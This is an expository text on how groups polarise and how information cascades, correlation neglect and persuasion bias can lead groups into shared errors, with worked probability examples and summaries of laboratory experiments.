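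Brauer and colleagues wanted to know how much of group polarisation comes from speaking and how much from listening. In an ordinary discussion, a topic that people talk about often is also one they hear about often, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers therefore had members of like-minded groups meet in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges. In each, one student spoke for 30 seconds and then the other did, with no questions or replies. A schedule determined who spoke about what, so that a student might state an opinion on one issue six times but hear about it only twice.

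The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the midpoint of a 29-point scale, so the score could range from 0 to 14. Adjusted for initial opinions, the score averaged 5.81 on issues the students had discussed and 4.84 on issues they had not. Each additional time a student stated an opinion added 0.09 points. Hearing one more statement from someone else had no reliable effect. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

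These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each process contributed. The schedule had the average student speak 2.6 times about each of the five issues on which the group leaned the same way, and hear about it from 1.4 people. Speaking would account for about 0.23 points of the 0.97-point difference (roughly a quarter), and hearing from different people for about 0.29 points (30%). The rest is unexplained. The estimate assumes that every repetition has the same effect, which may not be true.

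In recordings of 16 groups, whether others took up a speaker's arguments also seemed to matter. In groups whose members reused one another's arguments more, stating an opinion was more strongly associated with becoming extreme (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation was still 0.54 after the researchers accounted for the quality of the arguments.

The researchers then tested this in 16-minute discussions among groups of three. In half of the groups, they secretly told one member to reuse the others' arguments as much as possible, and in the other half they told one member to avoid doing so. Each additional time someone stated an opinion was associated with views 0.44 points more extreme in the groups where a member reused arguments, and 0.14 points more extreme in the groups where a member avoided it. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers left out one group,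 whose members said "I don't know anything about this issue" at least 30 times.

The instructions in this experiment changed how closely speaking was linked to extremity, but they did not clearly change how far the groups polarised. Extremity rose overall, from 8.36 to 8.85, but not reliably more in the groups with a member who reused arguments. The instructions may also have been too weak a test, since in a sample of groups that were supposed to avoid reusing one another's arguments, members still did so an average of six times, compared with 11 times in the others.

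Brauer and colleagues thought that somebody else repeating an argument most likely matters because speakers take it as a sign that their argument was good. People may also become more confident because others agree with them, even if nobody gives a reason. Baron and colleagues called this corroboration and tested it in four studies in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996).

In one study, dental patients gave more extreme ratings of the comfort of the dentist's chair if another patient or the dentist had agreed with them. In another, women at a college rated how attractive people were, and their ratings became more extreme after agreement and less extreme after disagreement. In a third, people gave more money to charity if others had supported their views, so agreement can affect behaviour as well as ratings.

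Baron and colleagues concluded that agreement makes people more extreme by making them more confident. People who are unsure have a reason to answer moderately, and agreement removes some of their doubt. Statistical analysis in the fourth study supported this, but one result does not fit very well. Agreement and disagreement affected people's confidence more after a brief glimpse of what they were rating than after a longer look, but they did not affect how extreme the ratings were any more. If confidence were the whole explanation, both effects should have been larger after the brief glimpse.

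Listeners can also mistake repetition for wider agreement. University of Michigan's *Popular opinion not always so popular* reports that one person stating a belief three times was on average 90% as effective at making it seem widespread as three people each stating it once. A single talkative member could therefore make a group look more united than it is, which could affect both comparison and corroboration.

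### Do extreme members move less?

A group can also polarise without learning new arguments or trying to impress anyone. In *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* (2020), Matthew Turner and Paul Smaldino simulated people on a computer who influence one another's opinions. Those with extreme opinions were more reluctant to change them, and the simulated groups polarised as a result.

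Suppose three people hold opinions of +1, +1 and +4, which average +2. If everyone compromises equally, they meet at that average. But if the person at +4 is twice as hard to move, and so carries twice the weight, they meet at (1 + 1 + 2 × 4) / 4, or +2.5. This explanation requires extreme members to be more stubborn, which is plausible, but a simulation cannot establish that stubbornness caused the shifts in real groups.

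Turner and Smaldino also found that recording opinions in categories, as most questionnaires do, exaggerates how much more extreme people have become. If they are right, some of the shifts measured on short rating scales were even smaller than they looked.

In *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017), Gabbay and colleagues proposed that the way a group frames its question can have a similar effect. Suppose three people must agree on how much to bet on a team, and favour $10, $20 and $30. They discuss the team's chance of winning, which they put at 50%, 80% and 90%. The person in the middle is equally far from the other two in dollars, but their estimate of the team's chance is 30 points from the cautious member's and only 10 from the bold one's. The two higher bettors are therefore more likely to join forces, and the group may settle on more than $20 even though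 nobody has become more optimistic. Gabbay and colleagues add that the frame may favour one side of an issue, so that groups on opposite sides polarise by different amounts.

### Which explanations work together?

Isenberg's 1986 review compared the two main theories using 33 results from 21 articles. The average correlation with polarisation was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Squaring these gives 56% and 19% of the variation in the shifts, so arguments had the larger effect, but the effect of comparison was also substantial. Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and usually occur together.

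The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because a list of strangers' answers gives people only a weak reason to compare themselves with others, while well-chosen arguments give them a strong reason to change their minds. The averages measure the effect of each process only as experimenters produced it, and the balance may be different in a meeting of colleagues who care what the others think.

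The balance between arguments and comparison also seems to depend on the type of question. In a 1989 review, Martin Kaplan concluded that arguments matter more on factual questions, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and comparison matters more on questions of value, such as how severe a sentence should be. Hale (1984) similarly proposed in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* that comparison has more influence on more ambiguous issues.

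*Polarization of perceived Procedural Justice* describes two studies, one of persuasive arguments with 216 students from an introductory business class and one of social comparison with 429. Persuasive arguments polarised the students' opinions only when the procedure they were judging was unfair, and social comparison did so only when it was fair. It isn't obvious why fairness should matter, and separate studies are hard to compare, but the result is further evidence that each process can work without the other.

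In 2002, Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues found that groups talking by computer could polarise more when members could not see or identify one another. They attributed this partly to members raising more new arguments and partly to members trying to outdo one another. Anonymity ought to weaken the wish for approval, since nobody can earn credit for a bold opinion, but people may still want to feel that they are ahead of the group.

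In a real discussion, these processes probably reinforce one another. Members who find that others share their leaning feel freer to give their reasons, some of which are new to the others, and agreement makes everyone more confident. Mallinson and Hatemi, in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate the effects of information and social pressure in a discussion of a politically charged issue. Information had some effect by itself, but it had the most when it came from other people in the discussion.

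Researchers broadly accept that both arguments and comparison can polarise a group, but not how much each contributes.

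## How can a few early speakers lead everyone into the same error?

The order in which people speak can lead a group into error even if nobody wants approval and everybody reasons perfectly. Economists showed this with models of the informational cascade, a run of choices in which each person does best to follow earlier choices regardless of their own private signal. A private signal is evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar one the same year.

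### Why the third person ignores their own evidence

A committee's members vote aloud, one after another, on whether to hire a candidate, who is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member has interviewed the candidate separately and formed a good or bad impression, which has a 70% chance of being right. Members hear one another's votes but not their impressions, and each wants only to vote correctly.

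Ann votes first. She has only her own impression to go on, so her vote reveals it. Say she votes to hire. If Bob also has a good impression, he votes the same way. If his impression is bad, it exactly cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin.

Carol votes third. If Ann and Bob disagreed, their impressions must have been opposite, so Carol is in the same position as Ann was and follows her own impression. If both voted to hire, she knows that Ann's impression was good and that Bob's probably was.

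Ann's good impression makes the odds 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, that the candidate is good. Bob's vote is weaker evidence because a coin toss may have decided it. After Ann's vote, he votes to hire with probability 0.85 if the candidate is good (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if the candidate is bad (0.3 plus half of 0.7). His vote therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, which brings them to 3.05 to 1. If Carol's own impression is bad, it multiplies the odds by 3/7, which lowers them to 1.31 to 1. That is still a 57% chance that the candidate is good, so she should vote to hire.

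Carol would also vote to hire if her impression were good, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing about her impression from her vote. He faces the same odds of 3.05 to 1 as she did, so he votes to hire whatever his own impression, and so does everyone after him. On a committee of a thousand, 998 impressions would have no effect on the result. The last member would hear 999 votes to hire and should still be only 75% sure that the candidate is good.

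The outcome depends heavily on who speaks first. The committee hires the candidate if the first four impressions are good, good, bad and bad, in that order, but not if the same four come in reverse.

### How often is the cascade wrong?

Let p be the probability that an impression is right, and suppose the candidate is in fact good. A wrong cascade starts with the first two votes if both go against the candidate. Ann votes against with probability 1 − p. Bob then joins her if his impression is also bad, with probability 1 − p, or if it is good and the coin goes against it, with probability p/2. The probability that both happen is

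(1 − p)(1 − p + p/2) = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2

With probability p(1 − p), the first two votes differ and the process starts again with Carol. The long-run chance W of a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that one starts straight away, plus the chance of starting again times W:

W = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)W

Solving for W gives

W = [(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] / [1 − p(1 − p)]

When p is 0.7, this is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. When p is 0.6, it is 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. The table compares these figures with the error rates of one person alone and of a majority vote among eleven people who have not heard one another.

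| Chance that an impression is right | One person is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of eleven separate votes is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 1% |

If 101 people voted separately, each on an impression with a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong in about 2% of cases. The cascade would still be wrong in 37% of cases.

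Joining a cascade is rational because a cascade is right slightly more often than a person deciding alone. But people who decide separately tend to make mistakes on different occasions, so a majority can outvote those who are wrong, while people in a wrong cascade all make the same mistake. When a cascade is wrong even though most private impressions were right, listening to one another has amplified the group's error.

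Small changes to these assumptions alter the chance of a wrong cascade. If Bob and everyone later in his position trust their own impressions instead of tossing a coin, the first two votes reveal two impressions, and the chance falls from 25% to 16%. But if Ann is known to be a slightly better judge than everyone else, Bob and all the others should follow her whatever they think. The committee then relies on her impression alone and is wrong nearly 30% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of this research, note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted from most junior to most senior.

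The model also depends on votes being crude. If members instead stated how likely they thought the candidate was to be good, Ann's and Bob's answers would reveal their impressions. If both impressions were good, Carol would say 70% after a bad impression of her own and 93% after a good one, and Dan could work out which she had. Cascades generally disappear when people can adjust their answers finely and have a reason to do so. They still occur in Banerjee's model, where people can choose any point on a line but gain nothing from being close to the right answer. Copying somebody who may have hit it exactly is then better than adjusting the answer a little.

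### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade rests on the evidence of one or two people, even though it can look like overwhelming agreement. Suppose a hundred members have voted to hire, and the group then receives a bad reference that is as informative as one interview. The odds that the candidate is good fall from 3.05 to 1 to 1.31 to 1. The next member with a bad impression should now vote against hiring, because that impression lowers the odds to 0.56 to 1. Votes depend on private impressions again, so the group can resume learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that even public evidence slightly weaker than one private signal can break a cascade.

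In the model, wrong cascades start easily, but occasional public evidence can correct them fairly easily. When private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, people end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. That figure rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first experimental test of the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. In each sequence, six people took turns announcing their guess about which of two urns the experimenters were using, and were paid if they were right. Before guessing, each person saw one private draw from the urn, which indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. Cascades formed often, including some in which people guessed against their own draw.

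Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with sequences of 20 and 40 people for *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. Only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones produced a cascade that continued to the end, although in theory nearly all of them should have. In the rest, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, typically several times.

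When someone broke a cascade, their own draw had contradicted it 84% of the time, so the break gave later participants useful information. Among cascades that broke, more than 21% of the wrong ones gave way to a correct one, while fewer than 6% of the correct ones gave way to a wrong one. Groups therefore tended to move towards the truth, but slowly, because most broken cascades re-formed on the same side. Cascades lasted longer when private draws were more reliable. In one extra session with draws that were right three quarters of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade.

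People break cascades partly because they give their own evidence too much weight. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1. Someone trying to be right as often as possible would go against it at any odds above 1 to 1. The odds that Carol's signal was wrong were 1.31 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have trusted their own impression.

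Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, argued that Weizsäcker had overstated people's stubbornness by estimating the signals' reliability from the data instead of using the true figures. They corrected this in a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. Participants followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was better. They still favoured their own signals too much, but this cost them only about 13% of what they could have earned in the situations where they should have followed others. The bias also benefits everyone who comes later, because people who stick to their own signals reveal them.

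Urn experiments leave out ordinary knowledge. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) tested it with quiz questions in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*. Their larger experiment had two groups of 52 students. Each group answered 120 two-option questions, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster, which gave 240 sequences of answers. Students first answered each question alone, and later answered it again after seeing how many earlier students had chosen each option.

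| Share of students who were right | Sequences, answering alone | Sequences, seeing all earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 8 | 42 |
| 25% to 85% | 219 | 94 |
| Above 85% | 13 | 104 |

Seeing earlier answers turned many modest majorities, right or wrong, into large ones, but seldom changed which side had the majority. Of the 137 sequences in which more than 55% of students were right when answering alone, 11 ended with a wrong majority. Of the 60 in which 45% or fewer were right alone, 11 ended with a right majority. Copying therefore helped students on questions they already tended to get right alone, and hurt them on questions where most of them shared a misconception.

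### Can seeing others' choices improve accuracy?

Cascades go wrong because people's choices hide their private evidence. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, asked what happens when the evidence is public. Their experiments had 606 participants, most in groups of eight. Participants guessed the majority colour in an urn that held six balls of one colour and four of the other. In each of 20 rounds, they made a guess and then saw a new draw.

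In one version, everyone saw all the draws. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. The guesses added no evidence, since they could only reflect draws that everyone had already seen, but they let people follow the crowd instead of counting. A perfect reasoner would have done equally well in both versions.

Participants guessed correctly about 5% more often when they could see others' guesses. The advantage was clearest when the two colours had come up almost equally often. People then chose the more frequent colour 79% of the time when they saw others' guesses and 73% when they didn't. When one colour was well ahead, they mostly ignored others' guesses.

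The most likely explanation is that other people's guesses helped participants catch their own mistakes in weighing the evidence. Some participants were good at this and others were not. Both high and low scorers on a short intelligence test did better if they relied on others when the evidence was close. Groups agreed more when they could see one another's guesses, but in this case they were also more accurate.

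One weakness is that all the participants who saw only draws took part online at Ohio State University, while about half of those who also saw guesses were in a laboratory in San Diego. Agranov and colleagues found no difference between the online and laboratory sessions in which participants saw guesses, so the location probably doesn't explain the result. The benefit may depend on group size, though, because in an earlier experiment with pairs by Evdokimov and Garfagnini, seeing each other's guesses made no significant difference to accuracy.

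### How far does a meeting resemble a cascade?

The model fits quite well when a chair goes round the table asking for a yes or a no, because later members have heard the earlier ones. Someone with a private doubt may reasonably conclude that two confident colleagues know better, and not mention it. If several people do this, the group looks unanimous even if half its members had evidence against the decision.

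But people in a meeting can say why they hold a view. Carol could vote to hire and add that her interview went badly. If everyone did this, later members would know all the earlier impressions, and a large enough committee would almost certainly get the answer right. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) chose to study the case in which people see only what others do, partly because actions can be more credible than words. But committee members who want the same outcome have less reason to distrust one another's words. A cascade in a meeting therefore needs something that keeps reasons out of the discussion, such as lack of time, a format in which members only vote, or members who think their doubts are too minor to mention.

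Cascades are more plausible where people see others' choices but not their reasons. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites research on patients waiting for a kidney transplant, who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. An earlier patient may have refused for reasons unrelated to the kidney's quality, but the next patient sees only the refusal.

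In the simple model Ann votes once and never learns what the others thought, but in a meeting she can speak again and change her mind. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) describes a result by Elchanan Mossel, Allan Sly and Omer Tamuz about people who each receive one private signal and then repeatedly see one another's best guesses. If they reason perfectly, a large network of them will very probably learn the truth.

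If all eleven members of a committee write down a vote before they see anyone else's, the first round reveals eleven impressions. In the second round, everyone can adopt the majority view. If each impression is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. A second round is much less useful if the first was a cascade, in which later members copied earlier ones, because the votes revealed only one or two impressions.

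### Reputational cascades

Members may also keep quiet because they fear disapproval. In a reputational cascade, people publicly agree with earlier speakers to protect their standing, whatever they privately believe. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described this in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) and argued that informational and reputational cascades can reinforce each other when the public becomes alarmed about a risk.

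The difference matters if one member has decisive evidence. If Carol discovers that the candidate forged a reference, an informational cascade ends with her, because she now knows better than Ann and Bob. A reputational cascade may continue, because contradicting them is still just as awkward. If Carol votes with them to avoid their disapproval, Dan may take her vote as a sign that she found nothing wrong.

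In an informational cascade, the hundredth follower adds no evidence, so the cascade is as easy to break as it was after the second vote. In a reputational cascade, people conform because they expect to be punished for dissent, and each additional supporter can make dissent riskier. A small piece of public evidence may then change what people think without changing what they say. A secret ballot would reveal their disagreement, but it would not undo an informational cascade if members had already heard one another's views.

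There is less laboratory evidence on reputational cascades. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, included a version of the urn experiment that rewarded people for conforming, modelled on proceedings in which people have an incentive to produce matching reports. They observed substantial cascades. An incentive to agree can therefore produce a run of identical answers, but a payment for agreement is only a rough substitute for the approval of colleagues.

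People may also copy others to look competent. In a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, a manager copies an earlier manager's decision so as to seem more capable. That could happen even in a company where nobody minds disagreement.

### Can repeated turns prevent a wrong consensus?

The favourable result about repeated turns assumed that people receive all their private evidence at the start. In many organisations, people keep learning separately while they watch what their colleagues do. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) analyses this situation mathematically. In every period, each person receives a new private signal, chooses an action and then sees everyone else's choices, but never their signals. The title borrows Janis's word, but nobody in the model seeks unanimity. Each person only wants to choose correctly in the current period.

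For one person alone, the probability of a mistake eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−rt), where t is the number of periods and r depends on how informative the signals are. If n people share all their signals, the rate rises from r to nr. If they see only one another's choices, the rate stays below a fixed limit however many people there are. That limit is 4r if the signals follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). In that case, four people who share their signals will eventually be more accurate than a thousand who see only one another's choices, and choices in a group of a hundred transmit at most 4% of the private evidence in the long run.

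The error starts with a wrong consensus that forms early by chance. As evidence accumulates, each member's private evidence comes to favour the right answer, but each also sees that nobody else has changed course. One colleague's continued agreement is only weak evidence for the consensus, because that colleague may have private doubts too, but the agreement of many colleagues adds up. If each one's agreement multiplied the odds in favour of the consensus by only 1.05, the agreement of 99 colleagues would multiply them by about 125. A member would then need private evidence stronger than 125 to 1 to speak against the consensus, so members can all keep agreeing even when each has good evidence that the group is wrong.

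This is more extreme than the simple cascade, in which later members ignore their own signals but some of those signals may support the group's choice. It is also less permanent, because someone eventually receives evidence strong enough to break the consensus, and the chance of a mistake falls to zero over time.

The limit applies to how quickly the remaining errors disappear, so large groups can still be more accurate than small ones. If everyone's signals are equally informative whatever the size of the group, a very large group will almost certainly be right from the second period on, because its first round of choices reveals so much. Large groups do worse if a fixed amount of evidence is spread more thinly as the group grows. Harel and colleagues show that members of a very large group will then almost certainly repeat the first-round majority's choice for any given number of periods.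 In their example with normally distributed signals, that majority is right at most about 84% of the time.

Agranov and colleagues tested a similar situation in their urn experiment by letting some groups see one another's guesses but not one another's draws. These participants did better than people who saw only their own draws, and worse than people who saw everyone's. In these groups, eight members did no better than four, but when participants could see both the draws and the guesses, the larger groups were about 10% more likely to be right. This pattern is what the theory would suggest, although twenty rounds are too few to test a theorem about the long run.

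## When does agreement give good reason for more confidence?

Suppose three people each put the odds that a claim is true at 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%, and then discover that they agree. How much more confident they should become depends on what they based those odds on.

Suppose three people begin with no view either way on a yes-or-no question, and each consults a separate source that is right two times in three. If the sources err independently and all give the same answer, each doubles the odds that it is correct. Together they justify odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. The group is right to be more confident than any member was after consulting one source. Out of every 27 such groups, about nine would find all their sources in agreement, and eight of those nine would be right.

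If all three have instead read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, so the odds should stay at 2 to 1. Groups like this always agree, but they are right only two times in three. A listener who hears three people say "2 to 1" cannot tell whether their evidence is shared or independent.

The mistake grows if people keep talking. If the three readers treat one another's stated odds as new evidence, each of them multiplies three sets of odds and reaches 8 to 1. In the next round they all hear 8 to 1 from the others and multiply again, which gives 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1. They are now 99.8% sure of something based on a single report that has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Even with separate sources, the second multiplication would be a mistake, because odds of 8 to 1 would already include all three sources.

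On average, the extra confidence makes the group's judgement worse, although it doesn't change which side the group favours and brings the group closer to the truth if the claim is true. Counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, the average squared error of the readers' stated probability is 0.22 at 67%, 0.27 at 89% and 0.33 at 99.8%. A group that acts only when it is 95% sure would wait after reading the report but act after two rounds of discussion, and it would be wrong to act one time in three.

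Agreement about shared evidence can justify more confidence, because people sometimes misread the evidence. If each reader has a 10% chance of misunderstanding which conclusion the report supports, one reader alone should put the odds at only 1.73 to 1. Three readers who agree have almost certainly understood it, and can put the odds at just under 2 to 1. The benefit that Agranov and colleagues found in their urn experiment probably arose in this way. But such agreement cannot raise the odds above what a perfect reading of the report would justify.

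### How many separate opinions does a group have?

Most groups fall between these two cases. Their members share some sources and have others to themselves, so their errors are partly correlated. A standard formula converts a number of correlated opinions into the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of errors is equally correlated. If each person's error has variance v, the average of n correlated errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent errors has variance v/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

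Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent opinions. A hundred count as about 3.3. However many people are added, the number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is also about 3.3. The table applies this to people who each hold odds of 2 to 1, assuming that their errors are normally distributed.

| People | Effective number if r = 0.3 | Odds this justifies | Odds if they assume independence |
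|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.7 to 1 (79%) | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.5 to 1 (87%) | 1,024 to 1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.6 to 1 (91%) | more than 10³⁰ to 1 |

Nobody in a meeting knows the value of r, so the formula is mainly useful as a warning that a modest correlation makes most members of a large group redundant.

### Estimates that should move past everyone's

In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) apply the same reasoning to estimates of a quantity. Suppose three people each take a reading of how far a quantity is above or below its usual value, and they get 0, 1 and 2. Large departures are rare enough, and the readings noisy enough, that each person should estimate only a fifth of their own reading, so their separate estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

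If the errors in the readings are independent, three readings together deserve more trust than one. In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, prior knowledge is worth four readings, so the best estimate is (0 + 1 + 2)/(4 + 3), or 0.43. The group's estimate should therefore end up further from 0 than any member's own estimate was. Perfect reasoners would make this shift, even though it looks like a clear case of people getting carried away.

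So when a mock jury awarded more than any of its members had favoured beforehand, that did not by itself prove the jurors had reasoned badly. But jurors have all watched the same trial, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If half the variance in the errors comes from a shared source, the best estimate in the example falls from 0.43 to 0.27, back inside the range of the members' own estimates.

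Glaeser and Sunstein call people who fail to make this correction Credulous Bayesians. Such people weigh independent opinions correctly but underestimate how much the opinions they hear have in common. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and its effect depends on group size. The next table continues the example with half of the error variance shared and gives the average squared error of the final estimate.

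| People | Average of separate estimates, no discussion | Discussion, allowing for the shared error | Discussion, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Ten people do slightly better than the average of their separate estimates if they allow for the shared error, but much worse if they ignore it. This is error amplification, and adding more people makes it worse. Glaeser and Sunstein prove that accuracy can fall as groups grow, but only if people are credulous enough and enough of the error is shared. Otherwise, larger groups are still more accurate.

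A mixture of sources helps credulous people most. If five of the ten people rely on one source and five on another, the error of the credulous group, which ignores the sharing of sources, drops from 0.30 to 0.17. The careful group's error drops only from 0.17 to 0.14, because it was less overconfident to begin with.

Glaeser and Sunstein think credulity explains the Colorado experiment better than learning does. People in Boulder had heard the same arguments about same-sex unions and affirmative action for years, so they could hardly have learned much from one another's opinions. This explanation is plausible, but Glaeser and Sunstein infer it from how familiar the issues were rather than from a count of what people said in the discussions.

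### Persuasion bias and naive herding

People who counted the same evidence again in every round would become absurdly certain of almost everything they discussed, so economists have studied milder versions of the mistake. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, and call this failure persuasion bias. As a result, a person's influence on the group in their model depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

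The three guesses of 70, 90 and 110, where the truth was 100, illustrate this. Suppose the person who guessed 70 talks to both of the others, who never talk to each other. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own view and the views they hear. The other two hear the guess of 70 directly, and the person who made it then hears it again as part of their revised opinions. That guess ends up with 3/7 of the weight, while the others have 2/7 each, and the group settles on 87.1. The simple average was 90, so discussion has increased the error from 10 to 12.9. If the person who guessed 110 had been in the middle instead, the group would have settled on 92.9, reducing the error to 7.1. Persuasion bias therefore makes a group's accuracy depend partly on who talks to whom.

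The model has a second consequence, which is that people's opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left–right spectrum.

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin applied a similar idea to people who choose one after another, in papers from 2010 and 2014. Their naive herders treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal, forgetting that earlier people also copied. In the hiring committee, where each interview gives the right impression 70% of the time, a perfect reasoner who hears ten votes to hire knows that a cascade has formed and puts the odds at only 3.05 to 1 in the candidate's favour. A naive herder counts the votes as ten good interviews and puts the odds at about 4,800 to 1.

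This difference matters when new evidence arrives. A bad reference as informative as one interview can break a rational cascade, but it lowers the naive herder's odds only to about 2,050 to 1. Eyster and Rabin showed that naive herders can become fully confident of the wrong answer in the long run, so their herds lack the fragility that makes rational cascades fairly easy to correct.

### Do people notice that opinions share a source?

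Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for the mistake in a setting with no social pressure, no uncertainty about anyone's motives, and no hidden sources. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an estimate.

In one task the true number was 10, and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Some participants saw these four numbers. Others saw A's estimate of 12 and its averages with B's, C's and D's estimates, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. Both versions gave the same information, since the original estimates can be worked out from the averages. For example, B's must be 9 if its average with A's 12 is 10.5. The best answer was the mean of the four original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four numbers in the second version gives 9.88, because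 A's estimate then counts far more than the others.

Participants who saw the original estimates gave a median answer of 8, and those who saw the averages gave 9.1. The two groups' answers differed reliably in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction that correlation neglect predicts. On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction), Enke and Zimmermann put the median participant who saw averages at 0.68. Most people corrected either almost fully or hardly at all.

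Tripling the reward made people take longer but did not reduce the mistake. The mathematics was apparently not the main obstacle either. The bias fell substantially when participants alternated between the two versions, so that the instructions drew their attention to the difference. It disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, though this version was very easy because the average on the screen was the right answer. Adding two redundant messages brought the bias back, even though the necessary arithmetic was no harder. People seem able to correct for a shared source once they notice it, and a larger number of messages makes it harder to notice.

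Correlation neglect cost participants about €2.70, almost half of what they could typically earn for accuracy. Yet the naive answer was closer to the truth than the best answer in four of the ten tasks. In the task with 10 items, for example, the naive answer of 9.88 was closer than the best answer of 7.75 because A's estimate happened to be fairly good. Counting a source several times makes estimates depend more on how accurate that source happens to be, rather than pushing them consistently up or down. Since the source is sometimes accurate, it is hard to learn from experience that this is a mistake. In a related market experiment, Enke and Zimmermann found that traders learned little even when they saw the true values after every round.

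### When following others is worse than ignoring them

Computers did the averaging in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2018), Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker replaced the computers with people who were trying to learn from one another.

The experiment involved 168 students at University College London. Each student privately saw the result of 100 simulated coin flips, expressed as the number of heads minus the number of tails. They then had to announce the sum of their own result and all the results from earlier turns. A perfect answer earned £24, and students lost 25p for each unit of error.

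In one version, students took turns and saw all earlier announcements. The right method was to add one's own result to the last announcement, which already included everything before it. Three quarters of the students did this. Average earnings were £18.25, compared with £16.99 if everyone had announced only their own results. Learning from others helped, although the minority who added up several earlier announcements passed errors on to everyone after them.

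In the other version, four students moved at once. In the second turn, each student should add their own result to the four announcements from the first turn, so all four second-turn announcements include the same first-turn results. A student in the third turn who adds up the second-turn announcements therefore counts each first-turn result four times, and must subtract the first-turn announcements three times so that each counts only once. Eyster and colleagues call this subtraction anti-imitation.

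The three people with odds face the same problem. Suppose they have correctly pooled separate sources to reach 8 to 1. Each then finds one more independent source that doubles the odds, and announces 16 to 1. Multiplying the three announcements gives 4,096 to 1, but this counts the original 8 to 1 three times. Dividing by 8 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of 64 to 1.

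Students subtracted correctly in about 35% of third-turn decisions and 10% of later ones. That is impressive for such an unintuitive step, but far from enough to prevent overcounting. According to statistical estimates, first-turn results counted about three times in third-turn answers and nearly 20 times in sixth-turn answers, when they should have counted once.

One game began with results of −8, −10, −6 and 6. By the last turn, all the earlier results added up to −12, yet three of the four students announced −1,654, −2,046 and −1,732. The student who announced −2,046 had calculated correctly on the assumption that everyone else had too. That method works only if the earlier announcements are sound, so one careful person could not correct the group's answer.

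Students in this version earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring one another. In the last three turns, they earned £8.90 instead of £16.60. Eyster and colleagues believe this was the first experiment in which the chance to learn from others left people worse off on average.

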